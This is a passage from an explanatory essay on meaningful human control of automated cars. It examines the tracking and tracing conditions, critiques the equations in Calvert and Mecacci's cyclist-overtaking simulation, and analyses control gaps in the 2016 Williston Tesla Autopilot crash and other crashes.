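Suppose two identical cars leave the ring road at the same exit, with the same references, errors and steering movements. One driver knows that her car's sensors can miss a motorbike in the right-hand lane, and she accepts that looking for one is her job. The other driver believes that his car detects everything, and nobody at the manufacturer or the regulator makes up for his ignorance. Only the first car meets the tracing condition, although every signal in the two control loops could be the same unless a motorbike turns up.

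Tracing is therefore a set of requirements for the people attached to the loop, not a signal that an instrument on the car could measure. These requirements resemble a speed sensor's data sheet, which gives the range in which the sensor works, but they also require people to understand their own responsibility. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes both tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements, and that description fits tracing exactly.

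Calvert and Mecacci break down the requirement in a taxonomy with two main branches, "Knowledge and Capacity" and "Moral awareness". Knowledge comes from training, which may be formal (lessons) or informal (reading the manual), and from experience, which may be active or passive, regular or irregular. Capacity depends on the task, which they describe using Michon's range from general plans to operations that drivers carry out without thinking. Moral awareness means that the person in control knows generally accepted values, is clear about her own role, and accepts moral and legal responsibility for what the system does.

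The woman on the ring road could meet some of these requirements and miss others. She may be able to choose an exit but not to take over the steering during a lane change. She may know that the law holds her responsible but not that heavy rain affects the sensors. More experience would not necessarily help, because she would learn little about the lane change in the rain from a hundred uneventful ones in dry weather.

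The 2020 paper thus uses Michon's levels to classify both people's reasons, under tracking, and their abilities, under tracing. A person's reasons and abilities can be at different levels. For example, a passenger without a driving licence has a strategic reason for taking the exit but no operational ability. Anyone adding people to a control loop has to record both the level at which each person's reasons apply and the level at which that person can act.

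Tracing can also lead to a designer. Calvert and Mecacci argue that a qualified driver does not bring a car under meaningful human control merely by driving it, because the system as a whole still has to meet the two conditions. In the table, the row for steering and speed lists no people because software both sets and follows the reference. That software must still be traceable to someone with the right understanding. She may have finished her work years before the trip, so a diagram of the car's signals during the trip would not include her.

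### How the published figures show the two conditions

The simplest figure in Calvert and Mecacci relates human users to the automated vehicle. Tracking brings the users' intentions into the vehicle, and tracing leads back through the chain of control to the users. The return path of a feedback loop carries a measurement that the controller uses, such as how far the car has drifted towards a lorry. Tracing instead provides information about who is responsible, which cannot correct the drift, so tracking and tracing are not the two halves of a feedback loop.

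The paper has a tree for tracking as well as one for tracing. The tracking tree begins with the people whose reasons can influence the vehicle, from the driver to society, and then places their reasons on the proximity scale. The paper's example is also a motorway exit. A driver wants to take an off-ramp, which is a tactical reason, and plans a lane change. The two trees list many more parts than the simple figure does, but they do not specify which part sends what to which, or how quickly.

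Calvert and Mecacci call meaningful human control a control philosophy and write that "in itself, it is not an operational control theory". They leave developing control theory to later work. They also deliberately kept the trees general, because further branches would lead into unproven theories and poorly understood concepts. The paper includes a small simulation that recalculates every tenth of a second whether a car should overtake a cyclist, but it models only that manoeuvre, not a set of nested loops.

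The 2024 chapter by Calvert and colleagues has a broader figure, the integrated system proximity framework, which adds vehicle and infrastructure layers to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's earlier diagram of people and their reasons. Each layer has a row of reasons and a row of "system control components", both running from distal to proximal. In the human layer, the reasons run from values and norms through plans to intentions, and the components run from society through designers and policymakers, then law enforcement, to drivers and passengers.

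Vehicles and roads have no reasons of their own, so the rows of reasons in their layers contain human reasons that somebody has built in. At the distal end, these include vehicle legislation, road design and the operational design domain. In *Automated Vehicles*, a simplified version of the chapter, Calvert, Johnsen and George give the example of a car whose sensors work badly in low light. Its makers can build in the reason not to harm people by restricting the automation to daylight. Similarly, the road designer builds reasons into the exit-lane markings on the ring road.

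The framework shows tracking and tracing as separate sets of arrows. The tracking arrows represent vehicles and infrastructure following human reasons, and the tracing arrow represents people's understanding of what the system can do. Calvert and colleagues' simplified version combines both sets in one figure, associating tracking with the rows of reasons and tracing with the rows of components. The tracking lines to the infrastructure are dotted because those links are often less direct. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) also combines the two sets in one figure.

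This arrangement agrees fairly well with the nested loops. The rows of reasons contain what the references should express, and the rows of components contain whoever or whatever compares and acts. Keeping the arrows separate also avoids suggesting that tracing is the return half of a loop. The rows of components include software and traffic signals, which cannot satisfy tracing, but Calvert and colleagues use the term "human agents" only for the people in the top layer.

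However, the tracing arrow runs from the vehicle's behaviour back to people in the 2020 figure, and from people to the system in the 2024 figure. In the chapter, the newer arrow stands both for people understanding the system and for people shaping the reasons built into it. In the simplified version, it stands for people monitoring the system. Other papers keep the older direction. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, defines tracing as the possibility of tracing responsibility for the system's behaviour to at least one human.

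On its own, that definition is too weak. A company could attach an employee's name to every software release, and investigators could then trace any crash to someone who had no idea what the software did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original condition rules this out, because it requires that person to understand the system or be in a position to. Requiring constant monitoring is stricter than their condition, since an engineer can understand a car's limits without watching it drive. Their condition describes what a person knows and accepts, and an arrow in either direction captures only part of that.

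The 2024 framework barely represents the control loops themselves. Calvert and colleagues describe the automated driving control system as almost entirely pre-programmed and made up of several control and optimisation loops, but they give it a single entry in the vehicle layer. They accept that readers may dispute where some components belong on the proximity scale, and they do not think the exact position matters. They are right for a classification, but position would matter in a nested loop, because an outer loop has to run more slowly than the one inside it. For example, they class messages sent to the car from outside as distal, yet a warning that the lorry ahead is braking has to arrive within a fraction of a second.

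### The search for a closed loop

Calvert and colleagues call their framework "a static representation of a dynamic system" and add a process diagram to make up for this. In it, experience on the road feeds back to vehicle designers and to society, who can then have the car or the rules changed. The diagram comes with a short formula:

Reasons_ADCS → Reasons_Human + b.

ADCS is the automated driving control system, and b is a buffer against differences between the system's built-in reasons and people's reasons. The buffer could be extra time for the driver to take over or a request for her confirmation. The formula is the closest the published work comes to reference tracking for reasons, with human reasons as the reference and designers acting as the controller. But it has no measured output, and without a common unit for reasons it could hardly have an error in the ordinary sense.

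In 2025, Calvert extended the process diagram to autonomous systems of any kind. It places the user and the technology at the centre and designers, regulators and society further out, and feedback again travels outwards from events in the world. He finds that tracing fits this framework well because it identifies the chain of people who can exert control, while tracking is harder to capture because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. In the nested loops for the motorway exit, tracking was easier to place because it had an obvious path through them, while tracing had no signal to represent it. This difference makes sense because Calvert's framework mainly maps people and organisations, while the loops map what passes between them and the car.

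Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) take an engineering approach in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. They aim to build a "holistic, cybernetic model". Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and feedback loops are one of its core ideas. The researchers compare an automated car to a horse, whose rider negotiates direction and speed through the reins. From this they conclude that control involves loops that engineers can build and test, and that people and machines can share or trade control at several levels. Their model extends from a single person and machine to organisations and whole societies, and relates meaningful human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability.

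A brief search in October 2026 found no later diagram that shows each loop's reference, comparison and measurement and marks where tracking and tracing apply. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the work is scattered across philosophy, traffic engineering and robotics. The obvious place to look is Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation on this problem, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

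## How have tracking and tracing been put into equations?

The simulation in the 2020 paper by Calvert and Mecacci assigns numerical values to tracking and tracing, adds them, and uses the same components to decide when an automated car should overtake a cyclist. Writing such equations requires deciding which reasons count, how much weight each gets, and what would show that the people responsible for the car understand it, all of which a diagram can leave open.

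### A car behind a weaving cyclist

The car drives at Level 4, so it chooses its own manoeuvres and nobody has to supervise it. On a two-way city street, it comes up behind a cyclist riding at a steady 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h). The car's desired speed is 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h). To keep the geometry simple, Calvert and Mecacci treat the car and the cyclist as points and subtract the widths of an average car and a cyclist from the width of the lane, which leaves 1.2 metres free.

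The cyclist's usual line is half a metre from the kerb, but the cyclist weaves around it:

sideways movement = 0.6·sin(t/−5) + 0.2·M(t).

The sine term moves the cyclist up to 60 centimetres to either side. M, a random number between 0 and 1, adds as much as 20 centimetres of wobble. The program has the cyclist's current position but cannot predict it a second ahead.

The car has 200 such encounters, one after another. Each lasts up to 60 seconds, and the program recalculates every tenth of a second whether the car should overtake. If the cyclist moves into the car's path during the pass, the program records a bad encounter. Calvert and Mecacci describe the example as an arbitrary illustration of their approach, and its settings as arbitrary but logical.

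### What goes into the score

Three short equations define the score:

MHC = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking = Safety + Duration

Tracing = Knowledge × Capacity

Safety and Duration stand for two human reasons, and each value measures how well the car satisfies that reason, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Safety is the general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, which Calvert and Mecacci class as a tactical reason. Duration, the strategic reason, is the driver's wish to complete the route quickly. The model assumes that the car satisfies all operational reasons.

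A wish not to hurt anyone would fit more naturally at the distal end of the proximity scale, among society's values. The two-rule algorithm for Lucy's and John's cars gives priority to the more distal reason when two reasons conflict. If the wish were classed as tactical, the driver's hurry, which is strategic, would override the cyclist's safety. The 2020 model avoids this problem by comparing how well the car satisfies the two reasons, regardless of their places on the scale.

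Safety depends on two gaps, one between the car and the cyclist (w₁) and one between the car and the centre line (w₂), and on the car's speed v:

Safety = [log(a₁·w₁/v) + log(a₂·w₂/v)] / b.

The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The modeller can adjust the formula through the constants a₁, a₂ and b. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because a few extra centimetres matter much more when a car is very close to something than when it is far away.

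Duration falls the longer the car takes to get past, and it also falls if the car departs from its desired speed. With the paper's settings, and taking its parameter c = 3 to mean a cube root, the equation becomes

Duration = 0.8/∛T + 0.2 × (12 − |v − 12|)/12,

where T is the time the encounter has taken. At 12 metres per second, the second part is simply 0.2.

Knowledge and Capacity come from the car's history. If k is the number of encounters so far and B the number of bad ones, the paper's settings reduce the two equations to

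Knowledge = 1 − 0.6/kʰ

Capacity = 1 − B/k.

Knowledge starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 1 at a rate that depends on h, for which Calvert and Mecacci give no value. If h is 1, Knowledge reaches 0.7 at the second encounter and 0.94 at the tenth. Capacity is the share of encounters that were not bad. The paper describes 0.5 as the base level of capacity, but under the equation Capacity drops to 0 if the first encounter is bad.

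### When does the car overtake?

The car pulls out when

2 × Knowledge × Capacity × Safety > Duration.

When the car first reaches the cyclist, the driver has lost no time, so Duration is high and the car needs a very high Safety value to go. As the car waits, Duration falls and the car will go at a lower Safety value, much as an impatient driver would.

If Duration has fallen to 0.3, a car with a Tracing value (Knowledge × Capacity) of 0.4 needs a Safety value above 0.3/(2 × 0.4) = 0.375. If Tracing is 0.9, Safety only has to be above 0.3/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.17. The table adds two earlier moments, assuming that the program counts T in tenths of a second.

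| Time behind the cyclist | Duration | Safety needed when Tracing is 0.4 | Safety needed when Tracing is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 seconds | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 51 seconds | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.17 |

If the program counts T in whole seconds instead, Duration never falls below 0.40 in a one-minute encounter and every bar is higher, but the pattern stays the same.

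More experience thus allows the car to overtake with less than half the safety it needed at first. Some of this is reasonable, since a skilled driver can use a gap that a beginner should leave alone. But a Tracing value of 0.9 does not require a very good record. After 200 encounters, Knowledge will be close to 1 unless h is very small, so a car with 20 bad encounters, in which it cut across the cyclist's path, would still score about 0.9. A car meeting its first cyclist scores 0.4 and must leave a larger margin, even though it has no bad encounters on its record.

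Calvert and Mecacci first write the rule without the number 2, then add it to balance the two sides. They say it has no physical meaning, but it halves the Safety value the car needs. Without it, the inexperienced car in the last row would have to wait for a Safety value of 0.75.

If the car gets a penalty in its first encounter, Capacity is 0. The left side of the rule is then also 0, so the car stays behind the second cyclist for the full minute. That minute counts as an encounter without a penalty, so Capacity rises to 0.5 and the car can overtake again, even though it only waited.

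### What happened over 200 encounters

Calvert and Mecacci report that as the car gained experience, bad encounters became rarer and the MHC score rose. They attribute the rise to increases in safety, in how well the wish for a short trip was met, and in the car's knowledge and capacity. The car also got past the cyclist sooner. (Their discussion says travel time increased, presumably a slip, because they count the change as an improvement.) The program could adjust both the car's speed and its distance from the cyclist, but it changed only the distance and kept the speed at 12 metres per second.

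Part of this improvement arises because the equations make knowledge rise with every encounter, whatever happens in it. A car that behaved identically 200 times and never had a bad encounter would gain almost 0.6 points of MHC just by continuing to drive.

The fall in bad encounters is more interesting because counting alone cannot produce it. After each bad encounter, the program adds a centimetre to its target distance from cyclists, so 20 bad encounters add 20 centimetres. Each one also lowers Capacity, which raises the threshold for the next pass, while growing Knowledge lowers it. Calvert and Mecacci do not separate these effects. Running the model again with Knowledge fixed at 0.4 would show whether experience, in their sense, made the car safer or whether the added distance accounts for the whole improvement.

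In the abstract, Calvert and Mecacci write that the case "shows the validity of the developed approach". In the body of the paper, they make the weaker and more accurate claim that it demonstrates a mechanism, and they warn readers not to over-analyse the absolute values. The simulation shows that a program can use quantities named after human reasons to make a decision. To show that the quantities measure those reasons, someone would have to compare them with something outside the model, such as cyclists' own judgements of which passes felt safe. Calvert and Mecacci don't do this. They also don't compare their approach with another method, on the grounds that existing approaches leave out the ethical considerations the paper is about.

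### The safety equation gives zero

The safety equation does not produce the results that the paper reports. Calvert and Mecacci set a₁ and a₂ to 1 and b to 5. If the car is 60 centimetres from the cyclist and 60 centimetres from the centre line, then at 12 metres per second each logarithm is

log(0.6/12) = log(0.05) ≈ −3.0.

The sum is −6.0, and dividing it by 5 gives −1.2, which the program replaces with 0. Changing the gaps does not help. The logarithm of any number below 1 is negative, so the sum is positive only if the product of the two gaps exceeds the square of the speed. The gaps share the 1.2 metres of free width, so the best case is 60 centimetres on each side. The car would still have to drive at less than 0.6 metres per second, much slower than the cyclist it is trying to pass. At any speed high enough to pass, Safety is 0 whether b divides both logarithms or only one.

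With Safety at 0, the left side of the overtaking rule is also 0, while Duration is always above 0.2 at the desired speed, so the car would never overtake. It would spend 200 minutes behind 200 cyclists and have no bad encounters. Its MHC score would still rise, from about 0.7 to about 1.3 if h is 1, because every minute of following would count as experience.

In the reported results, the car did overtake, so the program probably did not use this exact equation with these settings. The paper may have left out a symbol or constant, or the program may have used different units. Setting a₁ and a₂ to about 50 would bring Safety to 0.375 in the example above.

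The car's constant speed is also hard to explain, even with larger constants. MATLAB, the software Calvert and Mecacci used, computes natural logarithms by default. With natural logarithms, slowing from 12 to 8 metres per second would add 0.16 to Safety wherever the value lies between 0 and 1, and would lower Duration by at most about 0.13. A program that maximised the sum of the two should therefore have slowed the car.

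These problems mean that another researcher could not reproduce the simulation's graphs from the equations and settings in the paper, and the missing value of h is a further obstacle. The simulation may still have run, and its graphs may be correct. The arithmetic of the overtaking rule still holds, because it does not depend on how the program obtained its Safety value.

### Can a strong condition make up for a missing one?

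The original theory requires both tracking and tracing, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published six years after the simulation, still presents them as two conditions that a system must meet. A sum instead lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. A car with a Tracking value of 1.5 and a Tracing value of 0 scores 1.5, and so does a car with 0.8 and 0.7. Yet nobody understands the first car, so according to the theory it is not under meaningful human control, however well it behaves.

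Calvert and Mecacci admit that they chose a sum and equal weights arbitrarily, and that there is no evidence for or against the choice. But a few lines later they multiply Knowledge by Capacity, because neither is relevant without the other. Knowing how to drive is no use to someone who can neither move nor give instructions. The same reasoning is an argument for multiplying tracking and tracing instead of adding them, which would give the car that nobody understood a score of 0.

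The weights are also unequal in effect. Tracking can contribute twice as much to the score as tracing, because tracking is the sum of two values that can each reach 1, while tracing is the product of two such values.

Adding is also a problem within Tracking, because a fast pass that frightens the cyclist (Safety 0.1, Duration 0.6) gets the same value as a slower, safer one (Safety 0.4, Duration 0.3). The overtaking rule is better designed because it multiplies Safety by the car's record and compares the result with Duration. A Safety value of 0 therefore always stops the car from pulling out, but only lowers the score.

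### Whose knowledge does the model count?

Tracing is a requirement on people, but Calvert and Mecacci define Knowledge by the number of encounters the car has had and Capacity as the car's success rate. They refer to the knowledge of the "vehicle/driver", but at Level 4 there may be no driver paying attention. They assume that drivers or designers know their role, and so leave out moral awareness, the other main branch of their taxonomy of tracing.

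This assumption is a reasonable way to keep a demonstration small, but it removes what distinguishes tracing from ordinary competence. If the manufacturer copied the software and its record of 200 encounters into a new car, that car would start with a Tracing value near 0.9 instead of 0.4, although no human had learned anything. If an engineer learned from the record that the car pulls out just as cyclists are about to swing back, the engineer's understanding would improve a great deal, but the value would stay the same.

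Calvert's later work separates tracing from learning more clearly than the 2020 model does. His 2025 principles define tracing in terms of one or more knowledgeable and capable humans who are able to act. A different principle, "proximal updating", covers both a machine's learning from experience and the learning that drivers do on the road. Most of what the 2020 model calls Knowledge belongs under proximal updating. Suryana, whose dissertation Calvert supervised, concludes from simulator experiments that observers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone, which also counts against calculating it from a record of passes.

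### Nobody checks the gap during the pass

In Calvert and Mecacci's model, a car waiting to overtake a cyclist reassesses the situation ten times a second. Once it decides to pass, it carries out the manoeuvre "blindly", in their word, and reviews what happened only afterwards. The model therefore has one feedback loop while the car waits and a slower one for learning between encounters, but none during the pass, when the cyclist is in most danger.

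With the paper's figures, the car has to gain 12 metres on the cyclist to get past: 5 metres of following distance, 5 metres for the car's length and a 2-metre buffer. At a speed difference of 8 metres per second, this takes 1.5 seconds. If t in the cyclist's equation counts tenths of a second, as the model's time steps do, the cyclist swings from one side to the other in about 1.6 seconds and completes a full cycle in 3.1. In that case, the worst moment to start passing is when the cyclist is closest to the kerb and the gap is widest, because by the end of the pass the cyclist will be 1.2 metres further out, having crossed the whole free width of the lane. If t counts whole seconds, the swing is ten times slower and the danger much smaller.

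A real car would keep measuring. It needs about 0.6 seconds to close the 5-metre following distance, so a program that kept checking every tenth of a second would have around six more chances to brake before the car drew level with the cyclist. Without those checks, the car does not respond if the cyclist swerves during the 1.5-second pass, so for that time it is not tracking anyone's wish to avoid a collision.

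Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that a real car would need to react, and that without compensating measures the gap could shrink to zero and end in a collision. They defend the omission by saying that they set out to express meaningful human control in numbers and left control theory to later work. That is a fair description of their aims, but it means that the one detailed model in this literature leaves out feedback where a control engineer would most want it. In 2025, Calvert added redundancy (built-in safeguards in case part of a system fails) to his principles and remarked that the theory had so far lacked it. An example would be a second system that could abort a pass.

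### The missing laws and norms

The equations include neither traffic law nor social norms. The centre line affects Safety only as something to keep away from, so the model contains no rule against crossing it. If the law required 1.5 metres between a car and a cyclist, a car with only 1.2 metres of free width could hardly ever comply without leaving its lane, so it ought to stay behind. The model's car would still overtake once waiting had sufficiently lowered its threshold for doing so.

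The passing distance would have to be a constraint, like the speed limit on the ring road. If legality were instead added as a third term in the sum, a big enough gain in time could outweigh it.

The omission matters when an automated car comes up behind a cyclist. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discussed this situation. The reasons they mentioned most often for expecting the car to overtake included efficiency, compliance with regulations (including whether the law permits overtaking there), and the possibility of the driver taking over, which five experts described. The 2020 model covers efficiency but includes neither laws nor a driver who can intervene.

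Calvert and Mecacci excluded norms, values and law from the model because of their "immense complexity", and said that they planned to study them and hoped others would too. They are right about values, since it would be hard to write an equation for what a society thinks it owes to cyclists. But a minimum passing distance is a single number, which the model could have included as easily as the width of the lane.

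### Can meaningful human control be a number?

Calvert and Mecacci's most general defence of their score is that it is relative. They hold that nobody could establish a theoretical maximum for meaningful human control, and that numbers for it make most sense in comparisons, such as between a system now and the same system earlier. They also accept that putting numbers on values may require arbitrary choices, or psychometric methods like those used to measure attitudes. The parts of their equation cannot add up to more than 3, but they could reply that this maximum is a limit of the example and not of control itself.

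Even relative scores depend on the formula used to combine tracking and tracing. One car might have a Tracking value of 1.2 and a Tracing value of 0.4, and another 0.8 and 0.7. The first car scores higher if the values are added (1.6 to 1.5), but the second scores higher if they are multiplied (0.56 to 0.48) or if they are added with double weight on tracing (2.2 to 2.0). If the formula is chosen arbitrarily, the ranking of which car is under more control is arbitrary too.

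If one car is better on tracking and no worse on tracing, every sensible formula ranks it higher. Calvert and Mecacci suggest a comparison of this kind, asking whether one person is more aware of their role than another when everything else is equal. Such comparisons require only a ranking on each component. When one car is better at tracking and the other at tracing, somebody has to judge how much of one is worth how much of the other and put that judgement into the equation.

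In later work, the group has been cautious about the equations. Suryana calls the 2020 formal model hypothetical, says it relies on strong assumptions about how reasons turn into decisions, and adds that nobody has built it into the control software that researchers normally use for automated vehicles. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Calvert now praises the 2020 paper mainly for its taxonomies, and his own framework consists of nine principles and a list of questions for designers. But Calvert also welcomes a later method of scoring how much control each person has over a vehicle, and Suryana's dissertation includes ways to score a car's possible paths against people's reasons.

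A numerical score could be consistent with the original theory if tracking and tracing each had a minimum. A car below the minimum for tracing would fail regardless of its record with cyclists, and the score would compare only cars that met both minimums. The theory already allows for a threshold of reliability in tracking. Setting one for tracing would require deciding how much the people responsible must understand about a car before it may overtake anyone, which cannot be determined by counting the car's past encounters.

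## Why can a driver supervise an automated car and still lack control of it?

In Calvert and Mecacci's simulation, nothing checks the gap while the car passes the cyclist. In a Level 2 car, the driver is responsible for that check. A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows that it can go undone even when the driver has full authority over the steering wheel and brakes.

### The crash near Williston

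On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway near Williston. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path towards a side road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. It travelled about another 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. This account is from *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

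The driver was using two functions of Tesla's Autopilot. One held the car's speed and its distance from any vehicle ahead, and the other kept it in its lane. About two minutes before the crash, he had set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A motorist behind the lorry saw the Tesla for several seconds and thought its driver would need to slow down. The car had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither activated. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, from the road-safety regulator's inquiry, reports that the driver did not brake, steer or do anything else to avoid the lorry.

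The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that the automation's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB determines causes and does not assign fault or blame.

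### What the car responded to

Almost everything the driver did had the effect he intended. He set the speed to 74 mph and switched on the automatic steering, and the car drove at that speed and stayed in its lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car would also have stopped if he had braked in time. If only his proximal reasons mattered, the car would count as under his control, just as an old car with no automation would.

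He also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could respond to that more distal reason in two ways. Its sensors could detect the lorry and the software could brake, or he could see the lorry and brake himself. But the sensors did not detect it, and he was not paying attention. Meanwhile, the speed controller kept the car at its reference speed of 74, with zero error.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find two failures of tracking here. The car did not detect the lorry, and earlier in the trip it did not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene. They say it therefore could not keep him safe another way, such as by slowing down and stopping after he ignored its warnings.

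The car did have such a strategy, according to the NTSB. If the driver's hands stayed off the wheel for long enough, the car displayed a message to hold it. If he did nothing, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, and then displayed a final message. If he still did not respond, it slowed to a stop in its lane and switched on the hazard lights. But touching the wheel at any point restarted the sequence, and he could do this as often as he liked.

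This was a feedback loop around the driver. Its reference was an attentive driver, its measurement was the turning force on the steering wheel, and its corrections were the warnings. The measurement was the weak part because the weight of a hand was enough to register, and a hand on the wheel shows little about where a person is looking. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes, depending on conditions such as whether a vehicle was ahead. At 74 mph, the car covers 1.2 to 6.2 miles in that time. A driver who touched the wheel every few minutes could ignore the road for the whole trip without triggering the stop.

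The design also treated some of Tesla's own reasons as optional. NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the software imposes, from soft ones, which appear only as messages and instructions. The owner's manual said that the automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. US-27A had ordinary junctions, like the one where the lorry turned, yet the software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have accepted a speed of up to 90 mph. The software classed the two-lane road that the driver had probably taken earlier as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, and held the car to 5 mph above the limit there. Tesla could therefore build a constraint based on road type into the software, but it left the driver to follow the manual's restriction on road type, which was the relevant one at this junction.

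Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control. A car that reliably detected crossing lorries would have served the driver's wish to arrive safely without requiring him to do anything more. The weakness probably extended beyond that one car and driver. In March 2019, a partially automated Tesla Model 3 collided with another lorry at a junction in Delray Beach, also in Florida, killing one person (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020).

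### Authority without the ability to use it

A control gap occurs when neither the human nor the automation can carry out what the human wants. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, looked for such gaps in three crashes, including the Williston crash and a May 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. The reasons for the California crash were still unclear when they wrote.

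The third case is the clearest example of how a driver can have authority but be unable to use it. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver was there to intervene if the software failed. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined with 1.3 seconds left that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking by the software and had not designed the system to alert the driver, who reacted less than a second before the impact.

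On paper, each of these cars had a controller. Calvert and colleagues observe that a Level 2 car can always hand operational control back to the driver, whether or not the driver is ready. A list of who is assigned each driving task would therefore show no gap. Finding the gap requires checking whether the person assigned a task can do it.

A driver who supervises an automated car may often be unable to control it, because people who only monitor a system have too little to do and become less aware of the situation around them. They then react more slowly, and sometimes incoherently, when something happens. Engineers call such a driver "out of the loop". In terms of the feedback loop, the driver's eyes no longer supply measurements and her hands no longer make corrections, although nothing prevents either. The problem also occurs outside cars. Operators of systems that automatically hold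 a ship in position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", according to the 2024 chapter by Calvert and colleagues.

The same chapter gives take-over times of two to 26 seconds, from an experiment that Eriksson and Stanton published in 2017. At the speed of the car near Williston, a car would travel 66 metres in two seconds and 860 metres in 26. The participants drove in a simulator at 70 mph, the car asked them to take over when nothing dangerous was happening, and they could do so in their own time. They took longer if they had been reading. The experiment therefore did not measure how long someone needs when a lorry is in the way, but the range of times shows how much people vary, which is a problem for an engineer who has to choose one warning time for everybody.

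The times also start from a request to take over, and the driver near Williston received none. He would have had to notice the lorry himself, realise that the car was not going to brake, and then brake. A driver who takes over promptly may still drive poorly. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis that uses simulators and road trials, describes research in which drivers reacted more slowly after a period of automation and the sudden change of task sharply increased their workload.

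Three crashes can show that a control gap exists but not how common it is. Calvert and colleagues treat their cases as representative of cars at Levels 1 to 3, which is a large generalization from crashes chosen because something went wrong. They concede that a crash need not mean a loss of control, and that manual drivers might not have prevented these three. Their better evidence is the research on monitoring, because it concerns what people in general can do.

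That research has led to opposite proposals. Some researchers want drivers to take part in steering at all times, because they think monitoring alone will never be enough. Others would skip the levels of automation that require an immediate response from the driver and never allow them on the road.

### What automation leaves for the driver to do

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided what people do at work into skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. A driver keeps her lane by skill, without thinking about it. She gives way at a junction by applying a rule. When she meets something unfamiliar, she has to work out what to do from what she knows. Michon's levels classify driving tasks, whereas Rasmussen's categories describe how a person performs them, so the same task can involve different kinds of behaviour. Steering is an operational task that most drivers do by skill, but a driver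 who is on ice for the first time may have to think about it.

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) combined Rasmussen's categories of skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour with the SAE levels of automation. They used European standards for driver skills and road rules to quantify how much of each behaviour a driver needs at each level. As automation increases, the need for skill- and rule-based behaviour, which drivers practise most, falls quickly and unevenly, while drivers need more knowledge-based behaviour, which they find hardest.

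The driver near Williston did not have to steer on a straight road. Staying safe depended on two things that ordinary driving lessons don't cover. He had to know that the car might not detect a lorry crossing in front of it, and he had to keep looking for one after many miles in which he had not needed to intervene.

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, report that, under the framework, the critical gap between what drivers can supply and what the car demands occurs around Level 3, where the automation does all the driving within its domain but the driver still has to take over in an emergency. Level 2 also carries risks, since two of the three crashes that Calvert and colleagues analysed involved Level 2 cars. The framework only sorts and counts demands found in the literature and does not measure how well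 anyone meets them.

### Who understood the car?

Tracing depends on what the people involved understood and accepted, and nobody can now ask the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that he may have lacked training, experience with such cars, and knowledge of his own limits as a supervisor. They also suggest that the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about who was responsible.

The NTSB notes that the ten pages on driver assistance in the driver's Tesla manual contained 16 warnings and four cautions. One instruction was to keep his hands on the wheel at all times, but the car let him take them off for minutes at a time. Drivers who learn from how the car behaves will therefore learn something different from what the manual says.

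Because the driver was told to stay attentive, his responsibility can be partly traced to his decision to stop watching, as a drunk driver's can be traced to his decision to drink. But he is less likely than a drunk driver to have known the risk. Almost everyone knows what alcohol does to driving, while far fewer people know that watching a car drive well makes them worse at watching it.

The designers knew what the driver may not have known. Calvert and colleagues infer this from the makers' statements that their cars cannot cope with everything and need a driver's supervision. They also infer from the disclaimers that the designers did not fully see themselves as responsible for crashes. This second inference is weaker, because a company that disclaims blame has evidently foreseen that it might be blamed. The disclaimers show that Tesla placed the responsibility elsewhere, but they do not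 show what its engineers privately thought.

Calvert and colleagues add that the authorities who approve vehicles in Europe might also satisfy the tracing condition. In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened its evaluation of 43,781 Tesla cars seven weeks after the crash and later closed it.

Training drivers may not be a simple remedy. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that buyers understand these systems. Yet the examiners did not want driver training to cover monitoring, because monitoring would take extensive practice and personal qualities that not everyone has. Some preferred drivers to learn from experience, which does not settle who is responsible while they learn.

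### The evaluation cascade

To make tracing easier to assess, the Delft project devised an evaluation cascade, a table that scores four aspects of a system in order:

- A: whether someone or something exerts operational control
- B: whether a human is involved
- C: whether that person can understand and use the system
- D: whether that person understands their moral responsibility for it

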